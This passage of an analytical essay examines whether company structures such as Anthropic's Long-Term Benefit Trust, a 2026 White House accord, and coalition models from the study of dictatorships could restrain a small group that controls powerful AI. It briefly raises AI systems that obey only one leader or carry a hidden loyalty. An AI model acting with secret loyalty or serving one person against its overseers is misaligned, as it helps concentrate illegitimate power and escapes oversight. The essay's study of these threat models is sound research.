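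The trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to another party. The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold seats that the trust fills. However, because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

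#### How the arrangement can change

An agreement to share power is weaker if the people who made it can change it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the original rules for amending Anthropic's trust. The trustees and the stockholders could amend it together, as could the trustees and the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

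The stockholders' power protected investors if the trustees behaved unreasonably, but it also meant that the trust could restrain the company only as long as enough owners tolerated it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this criticism, and also objected that outsiders could not tell how large the supermajority had to be or who held the shares. If a few friendly investors owned enough shares, the trust would have little real independence.

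On 22 October, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the rules governing the company's trust were undisclosed. The registration statement followed four days later and created a separate class of shares, Class E, that lets employees other than the founders vote on a few matters. Against this background, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

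In 2023 OpenAI's employees overruled its board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its employees a legal way to do something similar. This could be useful because hundreds of employees are harder to corrupt than five trustees, and a trust controlled by the wrong people would need a check too. But employees also own shares and tend to admire the founders they work for, so they may side with the founders in the kind of dispute the trust exists to handle. The trust's members are outside the company, which is an advantage over OpenAI's old board, but like that board, the trust has no staff or computing power of its own.

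Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and, The Standard reports, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt by outsiders to take over the board. The trust should then become the strongest body in the company, though Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors. There is no public report that it has removed one or forced Amodei to abandon a decision. This is weak evidence about whether the trust constrains the company's executives. They may avoid decisions that they expect it to resist, or it may never have tried to stop them, and the public record would look the same in both cases.

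### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three measures: embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside an AI company and test its systems during development. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic will act on the other two measures only if the whole industry does.

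Outsiders know very little about the systems that AI companies use only internally. Evaluators working inside a company could help, because they have a better chance of noticing that a model is more capable than the company admits or that one executive has unusual access to it. But they will be an outside check only if the company can't choose who they are, limit what they see or dismiss them for what they report, and if they can report to someone with the power to act. The promises are too recent for anyone to know whether evaluators would expose a chief executive who had invited them in.

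On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it was voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight the companies agreed to.

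- Controls within the company, to monitor what models can do during training and deployment and to keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets faults fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes a similar check from outside.
- An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor and must see that the company repairs what they find.

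These arrangements are sensible for catching a dangerous model but do less about a dangerous executive. The accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. If each company hires its own auditor and each board picks its own committee, most of the scheme is self-policing, which is also Trump's word for it. Nobody has agreed to a penalty for leaving. A public promise might still have some legal force at a listed company, because investors could sue if the company advertised an audit it never carried out.

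The government has since taken further steps, but none makes the accord enforceable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The law firm regards the accord as a move towards lighter regulation and away from the approach Trump took in June, when he ordered a voluntary scheme in which officials could examine frontier models before release.

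We also can't assume that the President would be a neutral supervisor. In *AI 2027*, he ends up on the committee that controls the AI. If something similar happened, the official with the most power to punish a broken promise would be one of the people the promise was supposed to restrain.

### Can company rules hold political power?

Company law mainly deals with managers who waste or steal investors' money. Its ordinary sanctions, dismissal and damages, only work if a court can enforce its orders. Someone who could use an AI system to overpower a government would have little reason to fear either sanction. On this view, expecting a board to contain that person is like expecting an arms manufacturer's directors to prevent a coup carried out with the company's weapons. The directors might object, but their powers were not designed to stop a coup.

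The objection applies even more strongly to collusion. Shareholders and directors protect people with a stake in the company, and the victims of an abuse may have none. Becoming a public benefit corporation changes this only a little. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to make the directors of such a company balance its public purpose against profit, and they must own a minimum amount, which for a listed company can be as little as $2 million of shares. A public-spirited investor could bring such a suit, but a person the company spied on could not do so without buying shares. If the founders, trustees and employees all approved of the spying, their votes would still comply with the company's rules.

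Defenders of these arrangements can reply that a seizure of power takes time, and that a board or trust does not have to defeat it alone. Slowing it down or alerting others may be enough. OpenAI's obligation to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice helps with this, as does the rule that Anthropic must warn its trust before it transfers a capable model. Even though Altman's dismissal in 2023 failed, it kept him out of his job for five days and made his conduct a public question. If a government still has working courts and police, a few days might be enough for them to act.

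## Why would members keep a bargain that no one can enforce?

If a controlling group can ignore the courts or already runs the government, no higher authority can enforce the promises its members make to one another. Suppose they agree that one member will lead and the others will keep their seats, a share of the rewards and a say in major decisions. They then face the same commitment problem as states that bargain early over an AI project. The leader needs the others now but may not need them later, and they know this when they decide whether to help him.

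The rulers can't easily appoint a third party to enforce their bargain, so they are left to police it themselves. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), a study of dictatorships, Boix and Svolik point out that a body able to guarantee the bargain would also be a check on the powers the rulers want to monopolise.

Dictators have a poor record of policing themselves. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. But roughly one change in three followed the rules, so a theory has to explain why rulers sometimes keep their bargains as well as why they usually don't.

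The theories come from the study of juntas and ruling parties. They apply to an AI project only to the extent that its members are beyond the reach of the law. Fear of a lawsuit gives a chief executive a reason to keep promises, and a general who has closed the courts does not have that reason.

### Power taken in small steps

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who governs with a ruling coalition. The dictator can use his position to gain power at the coalition's expense. The coalition can try to deter him, but only by threatening a coup.

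A leader in this position does best to move gradually. He might put a friend in charge of security, move part of the budget to his own office, or stop sending his colleagues certain reports. No single step justifies the risk of a coup, since plotters who fail could be imprisoned or killed. Colleagues who think ahead will realise that more steps may follow, and that each one makes a later coup harder. If they were sure of what he was doing, they might well attempt a coup early.

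But they usually can't be sure. The new head of security may be the best candidate. If the coalition revolts at every suspicious sign, it will overthrow leaders who have done nothing wrong and risk a failed coup each time. If it waits for clear evidence, the leader can stick to steps that rarely leave any. Because a coup is so dangerous, the coalition will tend to wait.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps a patient leader. Suppose he needs ten steps to put himself out of danger, and each has a 10% chance of being obvious enough to provoke a coup. His chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If closer monitoring raised the risk at each step to 30%, his chance would fall to about 3%. The coalition has the same weapons in both cases, but they are far more useful when it can see what the leader is doing.

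Svolik's model can end in either a contested dictatorship, where the coalition can still threaten the leader, or an established one, where the leader has gained so much power that nobody can credibly threaten him. The second outcome is one-man rule. Svolik uses this model to explain why some dictators last for months and others for decades. Even if two leaders start with the same colleagues and ambitions, one can be overthrown early in his attempt to gain power while the other is lucky for long enough to become safe.

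When a group's members stop plotting against their leader, it is hard to tell why. The leader may be behaving well, or the members may have concluded that a plot would fail.

The leader also has to believe that his colleagues will leave him alone if he keeps to the bargain. Otherwise he gains nothing from restraint. Geddes (2009), in *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals*, argues that professional armies are better than others at giving a dictator this assurance. Their commanders can credibly promise to support him if he shares power with the officer corps, and credibly threaten to oust him if he doesn't. His best strategy is then to accept institutions that make him consult the officers. Members of a group who can't control their own followers may be able to make a credible threat but not a credible promise of support.

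### How many allies must revolt

Boix and Svolik ask when a threat to remove the leader is strong enough to work. In their model, the leader personally holds a share λ (lambda) of all the power in the country, which could include troops, money or officials who obey only him. When he took office, he needed a coalition with a total share of k0, so he recruited allies who held the difference, k0 − λ.

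Conditions then change. Let kt be the share he needs to stay in office at present. In quiet times kt is lower than k0, and he has some support to spare. If a fraction r of the allies desert him, assuming the allies are equally powerful, he keeps λ + (1 − r)(k0 − λ). He falls if this is less than kt. Rearranging gives the fraction of allies that a successful revolt must exceed:

r* = (k0 − kt) / (k0 − λ)

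If a leader needed 60% of the power to get into office and now needs 50%, then k0 = 0.6 and kt = 0.5.

| Leader's own share (λ) | Allies' combined share (k0 − λ) | Fraction of allies a revolt must exceed (r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | one third |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | two thirds |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | all of them, so no revolt can succeed |

In every row, the rebels have to take away just over 0.1 of the total power. As the leader's own share, λ, grows, that amount becomes a larger part of the allies' combined share, so more of them have to act together. When λ reaches 0.5, the leader has enough power without them.

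The formula is harsher still for a handful of people. With three equal allies, a leader at λ = 0.3 falls if two of them revolt. At λ = 0.45 all three must join, so he can survive by keeping just one of them loyal, perhaps by offering that one a larger share. (The number of members has other effects on whether a group holds together.)

A leader's safety can also be temporary. Suppose an economic crisis or a foreign threat raises kt from 0.5 to 0.58. The leader with λ = 0.45 now falls if more than 13% of his allies desert, and the one with λ = 0.5 falls if more than 20% do. Allies who can no longer threaten a leader may therefore regain that ability in a crisis, provided they still have some power of their own to withdraw. If a long calm instead lowers kt to 0.4, even the leader with λ = 0.3 can lose up to two thirds of his allies and stay in power.

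#### Would the allies actually do it?

Allies with enough power to revolt may still not do so, because each is safe only if enough others join. Boix and Svolik set out each ally's choice most plainly in an early draft of the paper. An ally who stays loyal gets the promised share if the leader survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who joins a challenger gets whatever the challenger has offered, minus a punishment if the revolt fails. In the draft, even a failed rebel can get something from the challenger, such as a senior place in an exiled opposition. Each ally has heard a slightly different version of the offer, because people in a dictatorship discuss such things in secret.

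This small uncertainty matters in the model. If everyone knew the exact offer, a revolt and continued loyalty could both be stable over a wide range of offers, and the outcome would depend only on what the allies expected of one another. When their information differs slightly, an ally who is exactly undecided cannot tell whether he is more or less eager than the others. He should treat every level of support for the revolt as equally likely, so to him the chance that it fails is r*.

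The rest is short. Loyalty is worth r* × share to him, because he keeps his share only if the revolt fails. Joining is worth the offer minus r* × punishment. The two are equal when

offer = r* × (share + punishment)

and the allies revolt if the challenger offers more than this. Suppose the promised share is worth 1 and the punishment costs 2. The table's values of r* then give the following results. The draft's model differs in some details from the published one, so this combination is only an illustration.

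| Leader's own share (λ) | Offer needed against an honest leader | Offer needed against a leader who pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | more than 1 | more than 0.67 |
| 0.45 | more than 2 | more than 1.33 |

If a challenger can offer 0.9, then at λ = 0.3 the allies will desert a leader who cheats them but stay with one who pays, so he has the incentive they want him to have. At λ = 0.45 they stay whether or not he pays. He hasn't disarmed anyone, and he still needs at least a third of his allies, but he can stop paying any of them because each is too worried about being left alone in a failed revolt.

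### What regular meetings can do

So far we have assumed that the allies know whether the leader cheated. In most dictatorships they don't, because the government's affairs are secret and the leader has the best information about them. Boix and Svolik assume that there are good years, when the group has benefits to share, and bad years, when it has none. Since even an honest leader shares nothing in a bad year, a dishonest one can keep everything in a good year and claim that it was bad.

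Suppose that one year in five is bad, leaving the leader nothing to pay his allies, and that he cheats them in one good year in ten. The allies then go unpaid in 28% of years, made up of the 20% that are bad and the 8% in which he cheats. If they revolt whenever they go unpaid, about 70% of their revolts will be mistakes. But if they never revolt, he can cheat every year. A group that relies only on the threat of revolt may therefore have to overthrow some leaders who didn't cheat in order to deter others from cheating.

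A politburo, governing council or legislature can reduce these mistakes. Members who meet regularly and see the accounts can tell a bad year from theft. Rules on who attends and how the body decides also give members something simple to watch. They may find it hard to judge whether a budget is honest, but they will all notice if the leader cancels three meetings in a row or keeps a member out of the room. For a group in control of an AI, shared access to the system's logs could serve the same purpose as the accounts.

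The leader has his own reason to accept this, because mistaken revolts can remove him when he has done nothing wrong. If he proves that the money isn't there, his allies have less cause to suspect him. Boix and Svolik therefore expect councils to keep a coalition together when it would otherwise break up.

The model also predicts when a council will stop working. In the earlier example, where the leader has λ = 0.45 and a challenger can offer 0.9, the allies would do nothing even if perfect accounts showed that the leader had robbed them. He then has little reason to keep holding meetings and faces no penalty for stopping. According to Boix and Svolik, rulers abandon institutions when power within the coalition shifts markedly in their favour. AI systems that obeyed only the leader would be one way to increase λ.

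#### Can a council change the balance of power?

Boix and Svolik largely treat the balance of power as existing before the council. *Accessing the state*, another formal model of dictatorship, argues that an institution can credibly constrain a leader only when it changes that balance. A council seat may not do much, but a ministry gives its holder money, staff and prestige, which he can use over time to become a plausible replacement for the leader. The paper describes this as how an institution can become self-enforcing, since the people it empowers can punish a leader for breaking it.

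Paine stresses that power-sharing also makes rivals more dangerous, because they can use a powerful cabinet post to stage a coup. A leader who foresees this may refuse to hand out posts that would make his promises believable, and offer titles instead. According to Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), a central idea of recent research is that rulers must share power to keep support beyond their inner circle. How much they share presumably depends on whether they fear losing that support more than they fear the people they would strengthen.

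Magaloni argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a power-sharing deal is believable when a party actually controls access to political positions and people expect the party to last. An ambitious minister can then wait for promotion instead of plotting, and in return the dictator gets some protection against conspiracies. If the leader can hand out jobs without the party, or if its members think it will be gone in two years, a minister has little reason to wait.

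### How well does the evidence fit?

Boix and Svolik report that a majority of dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, contrary to the popular image of unconstrained rule by one person. The proportion with a legislature fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s, and the proportion with a party moved between 80% and 90% from 1950 to 1990. A legislature can exist only for show, but these bodies are common enough to raise the question of what they are for.

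The first statistical test uses panel data, which follow the same countries over many years, to examine when dictatorships create and keep legislatures. Nobody can measure λ directly, so Boix and Svolik use two substitutes. The first is export concentration, which should make legislatures less likely because a ruler whose country depends on exporting one or two products, such as oil, may find it easier to control the money himself and do without allies. The second is the end of the Cold War, which should make legislatures more likely because many dictators lost the support of a superpower. Both results were in the direction the model predicts.

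In the second test, leaders with such institutions stayed in office longer than those without, and were less likely to lose power in an economic downturn. The downturn result is more telling because it fits the explanation about good and bad years. Allies who can see the accounts have less reason to blame the leader for a recession. Boix and Svolik add case studies of the Soviet Politburo and of Mexico in the decades before its ruling party, the PRI, became stable.

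These results are encouraging for the theory, but other explanations are possible. The end of the Cold War changed many things at once. Magaloni notes that dictatorships with multiparty elections displaced single-party and military regimes afterwards, and a dictator might have opened a legislature to please foreign donors without losing any power over his colleagues. Causation may also run the other way, if only leaders who already feel secure can risk a legislature. Gehlbach and colleagues point to a wider debate over this problem, which arises because no one assigns institutions to dictatorships at random.

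Timoneda argues in *Institutions as Signals* that a dictator in trouble first enlarges his coalition, which makes the existing plotters relatively weaker. He then creates a visible institution to signal how much support he has. Plotters become less likely to attempt a coup, and less likely to succeed if they try. On this account too, leaders with institutions last longer, but the reason is that the institution protects them from their colleagues, so a council might not restrain its chair. Statistics on how long leaders survive can't easily distinguish protection from restraint. A better test would be whether leaders with councils take fewer decisions that their colleagues oppose, but secrecy makes that very hard to observe.

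### Myerson's council

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson gives a different account of what a council does. He imagines an island whose ruler collects a steady income. Challengers turn up at random times, and to beat them the ruler needs captains who will fight for him. He faces a pure commitment problem, because the captains will fight only if they expect him to pay them afterwards, but between battles he would rather not pay them.

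Myerson compares three kinds of leader. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, that captain leaves but the others never hear about it. Under a weak court, the captains talk to one another, and a leader who cheats one loses the support of all, though he still rules until the next challenger arrives. Under a strong court, a leader who loses the captains' support faces a challenge immediately and is removed.

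In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler's income is 90 a year (taking the model's unit of time to be a year), and a challenger appears every five years on average. The ruler and each of his rivals have 30 captains. A captain will fight for 2.5 a year, so the ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. Allowing for the chance of defeat and the lower value of later income, his position is worth 100 to him if he keeps paying. If he stops, a weak court lets him keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenger comes, which is worth 360. The captains know he will cheat, so none of them will fight for him. A strong court reduces the value of cheating to zero, so he pays.

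A leader who can't be removed therefore has trouble getting into power. In the example, an absolute leader can't recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains. With a weak court, the limit is about 16, and with a strong court, he can still raise a force against rivals with as many as 38. An ambitious leader has a selfish reason to create a body that could depose him, because it makes his promises credible.

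The court depends on the captains meeting to communicate and treating an injury to one of them as a reason for all of them to withdraw. They can learn that something is wrong from a colleague's unexplained absence. In the model, a captain has little reason to make a false complaint, because it would destroy an arrangement that benefits him. The court also has to watch whom the leader recruits, because a leader who can freely replace his old supporters has no reason to reward them.

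Myerson acknowledges that the leader can cheat people whom the captains regard as outsiders without damaging his reputation at court. Even a strong court does nothing to prevent this collusion. Svolik (2012) treats the conflict among rulers and the conflict between rulers and the population as separate problems, and a group that has settled the first has more attention for the second.

But members can use the same mechanism on behalf of other people. If they come to see a breach of the constitution as equivalent to cheating one of them, the leader has to respect the constitution to keep their support. Myerson thinks this is more likely if a leader regularly proclaimed obedience to the rules while building his following, since a violation would then shock his supporters. He is less hopeful about leaders who rose through violence or corruption, because their supporters already know what they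 are like.

Stalin is an obvious difficulty for this argument, since he terrorised his own court for years. Myerson replies that a tyrant can create so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him, but that early supporters would never have helped him to power if they had foreseen this. He therefore treats such cases as exceptions in which supporters failed to see what was coming. He may be right, but people joining a new and fast-moving project could easily make the same mistake.

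### Information or coordination?

In both theories, the members should meet regularly under clear rules and must be able to remove the leader. The theories differ on what usually stops the members from acting.

Myerson sees members' expectations of one another as the obstacle. In his example, nobody should join a leader who has fewer than about six captains, even if the leader promises to give away his entire income, because so small a force is too likely to lose. Joining becomes sensible once people expect enough others to join. A leader in the same circumstances can therefore be widely supported or abandoned, and customs, speeches and public events can shift the group from one outcome to the other. A council matters because, when someone breaks the bargain, each member sees that the others have seen it too.

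Boix and Svolik accept that this could happen but doubt that it is usually decisive when the stakes are so high. They argue that revolts depend mainly on political facts, such as the distribution of power and the benefits of staying loyal. This is why it matters that members in their model have slightly different information. These differences remove the range of cases in which expectations alone decide the outcome, and leave a single outcome that depends on r*, the promised share and the punishment. Their council matters because it gives members better information about the leader.

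The difference matters for a group that controls an AI. Suppose each member can read the system's logs privately, but the members seldom meet. On Boix and Svolik's account, this access should do much to protect the bargain, because each member would know whether the leader was cheating. On Myerson's, it could fail badly, because five members might each discover the same abuse and wait for another to speak. A rule that automatically sends any alarm to all the members at once, and shows each of them that the others have received it, would help on both accounts and be easy to add.

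OpenAI's 2023 crisis gives some support to each side. The directors coordinated easily but lost because other people held most of what the company needed, as Boix and Svolik would expect. The employees' joint letter, however, showed each of them that the others were willing to leave. Many would surely have hesitated more if they had to resign one by one.

The two theories may also apply to different leaders. Myerson's ruler has no strength of his own and loses every battle without captains. In Boix and Svolik's terms his λ is zero, so the captains could always bring him down if they acted together, and the only question is whether they can coordinate. As λ rises, better coordination helps less, and beyond a certain point it doesn't help at all. Myerson assumes that every regime eventually faces a challenge it can survive only with willing supporters. That assumption would no longer hold if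 a leader had machines that could meet the challenge for him.

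## How many members can a stable group have?

In the models of Boix and Svolik and of Myerson, a leader has to worry that his allies will revolt. If a controlling group has no clear leader, each member has to worry that some of the others will join forces and throw him out. Whether they do depends on how many members there are and how strong each one is.

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), a working paper that became a journal article in 2008, models who ends up ruling in this situation. In the model, each person has a fixed amount of power that everyone knows. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can expel the rest, who then get nothing and have no further say. Those who remain divide the benefits. In the simplest case, they divide them in proportion to their power, so each person wants the smallest possible group that includes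 him.

### Why two members are unstable and three can last

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the rest. Because this definition refers back only to smaller groups, one can apply it by starting with a single person and working upwards. A person who rules alone has no colleagues who could expel him, so a group of one is self-enforcing.

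In a group of two, the stronger member has more than half of the power. He can expel the other and will then be safe, so the pair is unstable. Two members with exactly equal power would be stable, but only until either gained the slightest advantage.

Now suppose three people, called Three, Four and Five, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can expel the third, and both would gain at first. If Three and Four expelled Five, Three's share of the total power would rise from 3/12, or 25%, to 3/7, or about 43%. But Four could then expel Three. Three expects this, so he refuses to help. The weaker partner in any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so the three stay together.

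The group of three is stable because no two of its members would form a stable pair. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. But not every group of three is stable. If Five's power were 8 instead of 5, he would outweigh the other two combined and could expel them both.

### Why the strongest member may go first

Suppose a fourth person, Ten, joins with a power of 10, bringing the total to 22. Allying with him would be risky, although he looks like the best ally because he needs only one partner to reach a majority. Even two partners would have at most 9 between them, so he could expel both.

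Three, Four and Five together hold 12 of the 22 units of power, which is enough to expel Ten. They know their group will be stable once he is gone, so they expel him. Ten ends up with nothing, even though he held 45% of the power.

Ten could save himself by raising his power to slightly more than 12, since he would then outweigh the other three combined and could rule alone. He could also save himself by cutting his power to 4.5 and forming a stable group with Three and Four. They would prefer him to Five because the group's total power would be 11.5 instead of 12, and a smaller total gives each of them a larger share. Five would be out, and the former Ten would get about 39% of the benefits.

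*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) gives a similar example in which the strongest member has a power of 7.5. The paper says that no stable majority includes him, but this is a slip, because he would be stable with Three and Five, whose combined power of 8 is more than his 7.5. The others still expel him, because Three, Four and Five all get larger shares without him. He might persuade Three and Five to keep him by offering them a better split, but only if they believed he would keep to it.

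A laboratory experiment suggests that this is a real handicap. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) had four people compete for a prize. One had more votes than each of the others, but less than half of the total. When the players chose a coalition and a division of the prize in the same vote, giving the strong player more votes did not significantly change his chance of being on the winning side. In another version, they formed the coalition first and then divided the prize, which required more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with more than twice a weak player's votes could then decide the division alone in a coalition of two. The others avoided such players, who joined the winning coalition significantly less often and earned less on average. Letting everyone discuss the division in advance did not help.

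The head of a dominant AI company could face the same commitment problem when recruiting partners, however sincerely he promised to share control.

### Where the sizes 1, 3, 7 and 15 come from

If all members have nearly equal power, whether a group is stable depends only on how many members it has. The small differences in power break ties, because when a group splits exactly in half, one half will be slightly stronger.

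| Members | Who could expel the rest and then be safe? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Yes |
| 2 | The slightly stronger one | No |
| 3 | Nobody, because it takes two and a pair is unstable | Yes |
| 4, 5 or 6 | A group of three | No |
| 7 | Nobody, because it takes four, five or six | Yes |
| 8 to 14 | A group of seven | No |
| 15 | Nobody, because it takes between eight and fourteen | Yes |

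Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, so the next is 31. A committee of five would shrink to three, and a committee of nine would shrink to seven. Anthropic's seven co-founders match a stable size only by coincidence, because courts can enforce the contract among them.

These sizes are not a good guide for choosing the size of a real committee, because they depend on the members being almost equal in power. For example, four members with powers of 1, 2, 4 and 6.5 form a stable group. In any three of them, the strongest outweighs the other two combined, so no three could trust one another after expelling the fourth.

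A new member can upset a stable group. If someone with a power of 4.5 joins Three, Four and Five, they can combine with Three and Four to expel Five. The strongest member therefore has a selfish reason to oppose a newcomer, including one whose job is to protect outsiders.

#### What a supermajority changes

Requiring more than a simple majority to expel anyone seems like a natural way to make a group safer. Suppose the expelling group needs more than a fraction α (alpha) of the total power. If m nearly equal members are stable, the next stable size is the smallest whole number greater than m/α, because in a group that large, m members have too little power to expel the rest.

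| Power needed to expel the rest | Stable sizes up to 15 |
|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 1, 3, 7, 15 |
| More than 60% | 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 |
| More than 2/3 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 |
| More than 3/4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14 |

Higher thresholds make more group sizes stable, but they also make some previously stable groups unstable. Under a 60% rule, a pair becomes stable because neither member has enough power to expel the other. A group of three is then no longer stable, because two members hold about 67% of the power and can expel the third without the risk that one of them will expel the other afterwards.

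The rule can also change who loses. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, a 60% rule protects Ten, because the other three hold only about 55% of the power. Ten can then join Three and Four to expel Five. The new group is stable because Ten holds 10 of its 17 units of power, or just under 59%, which is too little to expel the other two alone. Keeping all four members for certain would require a threshold of at least 19/22, or about 86%, the largest share that any three of them hold.

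In this model, the threshold is the share of power that members actually need to win. A charter that sets it at 60% has no effect if members with 51% of the real power can ignore the charter. A rule requiring approval from k of the n members would help only if the AI system or its hardware could not run without those approvals.

### Do juntas shrink to one man?

In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock wrote, "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man." He thought this happens because sooner or later one member tries to gather more power than the rest. That member either succeeds and rules alone, or fails and the others get rid of him. Each failed attempt leaves the junta one member smaller, until only one remains.

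Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin replied with *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, which extends their model so that members receive benefits in every period, with no fixed end. In each period, members take turns proposing a new ruling group and vote with weights equal to their power. Each change of membership also slightly reduces every member's payoff.

If the members care enough about the future, there is at most one round of expulsions, at the start, and the group that remains is permanent. Three, Four and Five, for example, stay together for good. If the members care very little about the future, Tullock is right. Three and Four expel Five to get larger shares, and then Four expels Three, so the only remaining member is not the strongest of the original three.

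Three's choice shows how much patience the group needs. If he refuses to help Four, he keeps 25% of the benefits in every period. If he helps, he gets 43% for one period and then nothing. Let δ (delta) be his discount factor, the weight he gives to the next period relative to the present one. Refusing is then worth 0.25 + 0.25δ + 0.25δ² + ..., which equals 0.25 / (1 − δ). If we ignore the small loss from each change, this is more than the 0.43 he gets from helping when δ is greater than about 0.42.

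Most people would easily pass that test if a period lasted a few months. But a discount factor combines impatience with the time between moves and the risk that the whole process breaks down, as Heitzig (2026) points out in *Does the grand coalition form?*, a mathematical study of how groups make and break agreements. Even a perfectly patient Three would help Four if he thought the project had more than a 58% chance of collapsing before the next period.

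A much smaller risk of collapse would persuade Three to help Four if Four could not turn on him at once. If Three expects to last ten periods as Four's partner, he refuses only when δ is above about 0.92, so a 9% risk of collapse in each period would be enough. This is worrying for an AI project, because its members may well expect a war, a government takeover or a loss of control over the AI within a few years, which would give them less reason to protect their places in the project.

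Heitzig also notes that automated negotiators could cut the time between moves from years to seconds, which pushes the discount factor towards 1. But Three would be no safer as an ally for Five if Four still needed a year to get rid of Three, because Three would compare the extra benefits he'd enjoy during that year with everything he would lose after it. Faster technology gives him more reason to hold back only if it also lets Four expel him sooner.

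#### What happens when losers keep their votes

Acemoglu and colleagues compare the junta with a legislature, where members outside the government can still vote. With the same powers of 3, 4 and 5, Three and Four now form a lasting government without Five. If Four tried to drop Three, Five would vote with Three to stop it, because Five gains nothing from the change and dislikes the disruption. Three is therefore safe and has no reason to refuse Four's offer.

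The ruling coalition therefore has at least as much total power under a junta as in a legislature, and often more. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that this doesn't necessarily make the junta more inclusive, because fewer people may have had a chance to rule in the first place. The model also leaves out everyone who was never a candidate, so the members of a junta that counts as stable may still be colluding.

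The comparison means that if an AI project lets expelled members keep a vote or go to court, their colleagues will exclude them from decisions more readily, but exclusion will harm them much less. These protections are probably worthwhile, because losing a vote in a legislature is better than losing everything in a purge, and the losers can still stop the next step towards one-man rule.

### Would the balance survive in an AI project?

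The model's optimistic result depends on the members' relative power staying the same. If everyone's power grew in the same proportion, for example from 3, 4 and 5 to 6, 8 and 10, the result would still hold. In models by Jandoc and Juarez (2017), members of the winning coalition gain power according to their share of the prize, and the losers may take part in later contests. How the prize is divided therefore affects who can expel whom next time.

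An AI project could easily make its members' power grow unevenly. Suppose Five is in charge of training new systems and his power grows by 10% a year, while the others' power stays the same. After four years he has about 7.3, more than the other two combined. Shortly before that, Three realises that Five is about to expel him however well he behaves. Fear that Four would expel him next no longer restrains Three, since he is going to lose his place anyway. He helps Four expel Five, and then Four expels him and rules alone, even though Four's own power wasn't growing.

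Five could try to prevent this by giving up some of his new power, as in the case where the strongest member cuts his power to 4.5. But the others would have to be able to check that he had done it. A general can hand over a regiment in public, but it is much harder to prove that you have kept no copy of the model weights, or that a system contains no secret loyalty. And if Five can hide his growing power until it passes 7, he doesn't need to give up anything, because by then the others can no longer stop him.

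Power in an AI project may not be something that members can add up. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) lists wealth, military might and political influence as possible sources of power, and its model treats them all as one quantity. But if one member holds the weights, another the chips and a third the loyalty of the engineers, no two of them can run the project without the other. Nobody can then profitably expel anyone, however much power the model assigns to each. This arrangement is more stable than a balance of 3, 4 and 5, but it lasts only while each member's contribution is hard to replace.

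#### What an expulsion costs

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that members lose very little each time the membership changes. But a purge could halt the work or provoke the victim's supporters. A group of four nearly equal members, for example, is unstable in the model. If three of them expel the fourth, each one's share rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But if the fight stops the project for a year, each loses a year's share of 1/4 and needs three years of the larger share to make up for it. Members who expect heavy losses may therefore choose not to expel anyone, even from a group that is unstable in the model.

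Some members can still be at risk even when expelling someone would badly hurt those who remain, though, for the same reason that a supermajority rule doesn't protect everyone. If Four would be ruined by expelling Three later, Three can safely help him expel Five now. Five is protected if the first expulsion would do the remaining members a lot of harm and the second would do them little, but an AI project may work the other way round. Early on, most members probably have skills or supporters that the group would suffer from losing, so alliances among them are fairly safe. Later, when AI systems do most of the work, expelling people does less harm. Members might then be more careful about whom they help, but only if the balance of power has survived that long.

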